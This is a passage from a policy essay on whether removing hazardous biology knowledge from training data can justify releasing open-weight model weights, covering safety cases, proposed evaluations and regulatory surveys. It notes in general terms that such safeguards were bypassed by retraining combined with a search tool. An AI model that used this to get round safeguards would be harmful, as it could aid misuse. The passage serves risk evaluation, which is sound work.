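The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* argues that developers can provide many of these benefits without letting people download the weights of their most capable models. They can give outside evaluators better access, be more open about their methods, or publish smaller models. These alternatives work reasonably well for research but less well for privacy and independence, since the host still controls a hosted model and a smaller model may not be good enough for the job.

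Knowledge removal preserves most of the benefits of open weights. Filtering barely reduced the general ability of EleutherAI's models, so a hospital, a translator or a small company would lose very little. People who study the removed subject lose the most, but they can also use a search tool. This is a reason to remove the knowledge even if the protection is modest. But large benefits don't make a particular model safe, and a developer who cites them to justify a release still has to estimate the model's risk.

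### What a developer would have to show

*Beyond the Binary* suggests the safety cases used by the UK's AI Security Institute as a template. A safety case states a precise claim about a system, gives evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. "We removed hazardous biology from the training data" describes a precaution but not the risk that remains. A claim that could support a release would be closer to "an attacker with this model, a good search tool and a given budget is no more likely to complete the specified tasks than with the best model already available".

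A developer who made that claim would need results from several tests:

- **Search attached.** The model should attempt long, realistic tasks with an unrestricted search tool, alongside an otherwise similar model that has the knowledge. Training methods that localise knowledge would be handy here because they produce a closely matched pair.
- **Retraining.** The testers should retrain the model and then give it the same search tool, since EleutherAI's safeguards failed against the two together.
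- **The best existing open-weight model.** It should get the same tools, the same retraining and the same budget. Otherwise the comparison may mostly reflect how hard the testers worked on each model.
- **Better search in future.** At least one version of the test should supply the necessary documents directly.

The results then need to fall below a limit the developer set beforehand, so that the industry can't exceed it unnoticed through a series of small increases.

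Realistic tasks in hazardous biology are sensitive, so developers will have to test with harmless substitutes or keep the details secret, and either makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The tests would also be expensive for a small company or a university. It would be reasonable to require less testing when a model is clearly weaker than others that people can already download, as DeepSeek's lowest tier does.

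The developer should also say whether its case for release depends on the knowledge removal. If the model is safe to release because similar ones are already available, a failure of the removal would change little. If the model is stronger than anything available and only the removal limits the danger, the case depends entirely on a safeguard that users may be able to bypass by giving the model a search tool. Release would then require much better evidence than any developer has published for a language model.

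### Recommendations and rules

The major recommendations support removing hazardous knowledge but don't present it as a sufficient reason to release a model's weights. The Singapore group called careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out after release. It also wanted developers to test for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining, and suggested that they share their training-data filters, since none of them benefits from training on weapons protocols. Its list of priorities for open-weight models doesn't mention testing them with a search tool.

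*Beyond the Binary* recommends tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain openly available. If a frontier model crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, similar to approved access to medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others might use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. The paper describes unlearning as promising but early-stage, and says some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Even with approved downloads, one careless or dishonest researcher could make the release public and permanent.

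Casper and colleagues come closest to addressing retrieval. They want researchers to compare models with and without hazardous knowledge on complex tasks when both can use search, and to develop tamper-resistant safeguards against such tools. They also favour staged releases and better ways to trace modified models after release, such as markers embedded in the weights that could help investigators identify which published model someone had altered. They don't propose a threshold at which removal would make a release acceptable.

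There is little sign that governments give developers specific credit for removal either. When *Beyond the Binary* surveyed the rules in July 2025, the EU's were the most developed. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, advises developers of open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open weights are hard to monitor afterwards, the code stresses pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to later users. Knowledge removal could count as one of those safeguards, but the survey mentions no provision that treats it as grounds for publishing weights.

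The same survey found no enforceable US federal framework specifically for open-weight models and no targeted framework in the UK. China's 2023 measures on generative AI covered both open and closed models but dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Governments have been active since then, so there may be newer provisions that the survey doesn't cover. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reported in August that a more recent US scheme, the country's AI safety review, leaves out open-weight models altogether, so knowledge removal plays no role in open releases under that scheme.
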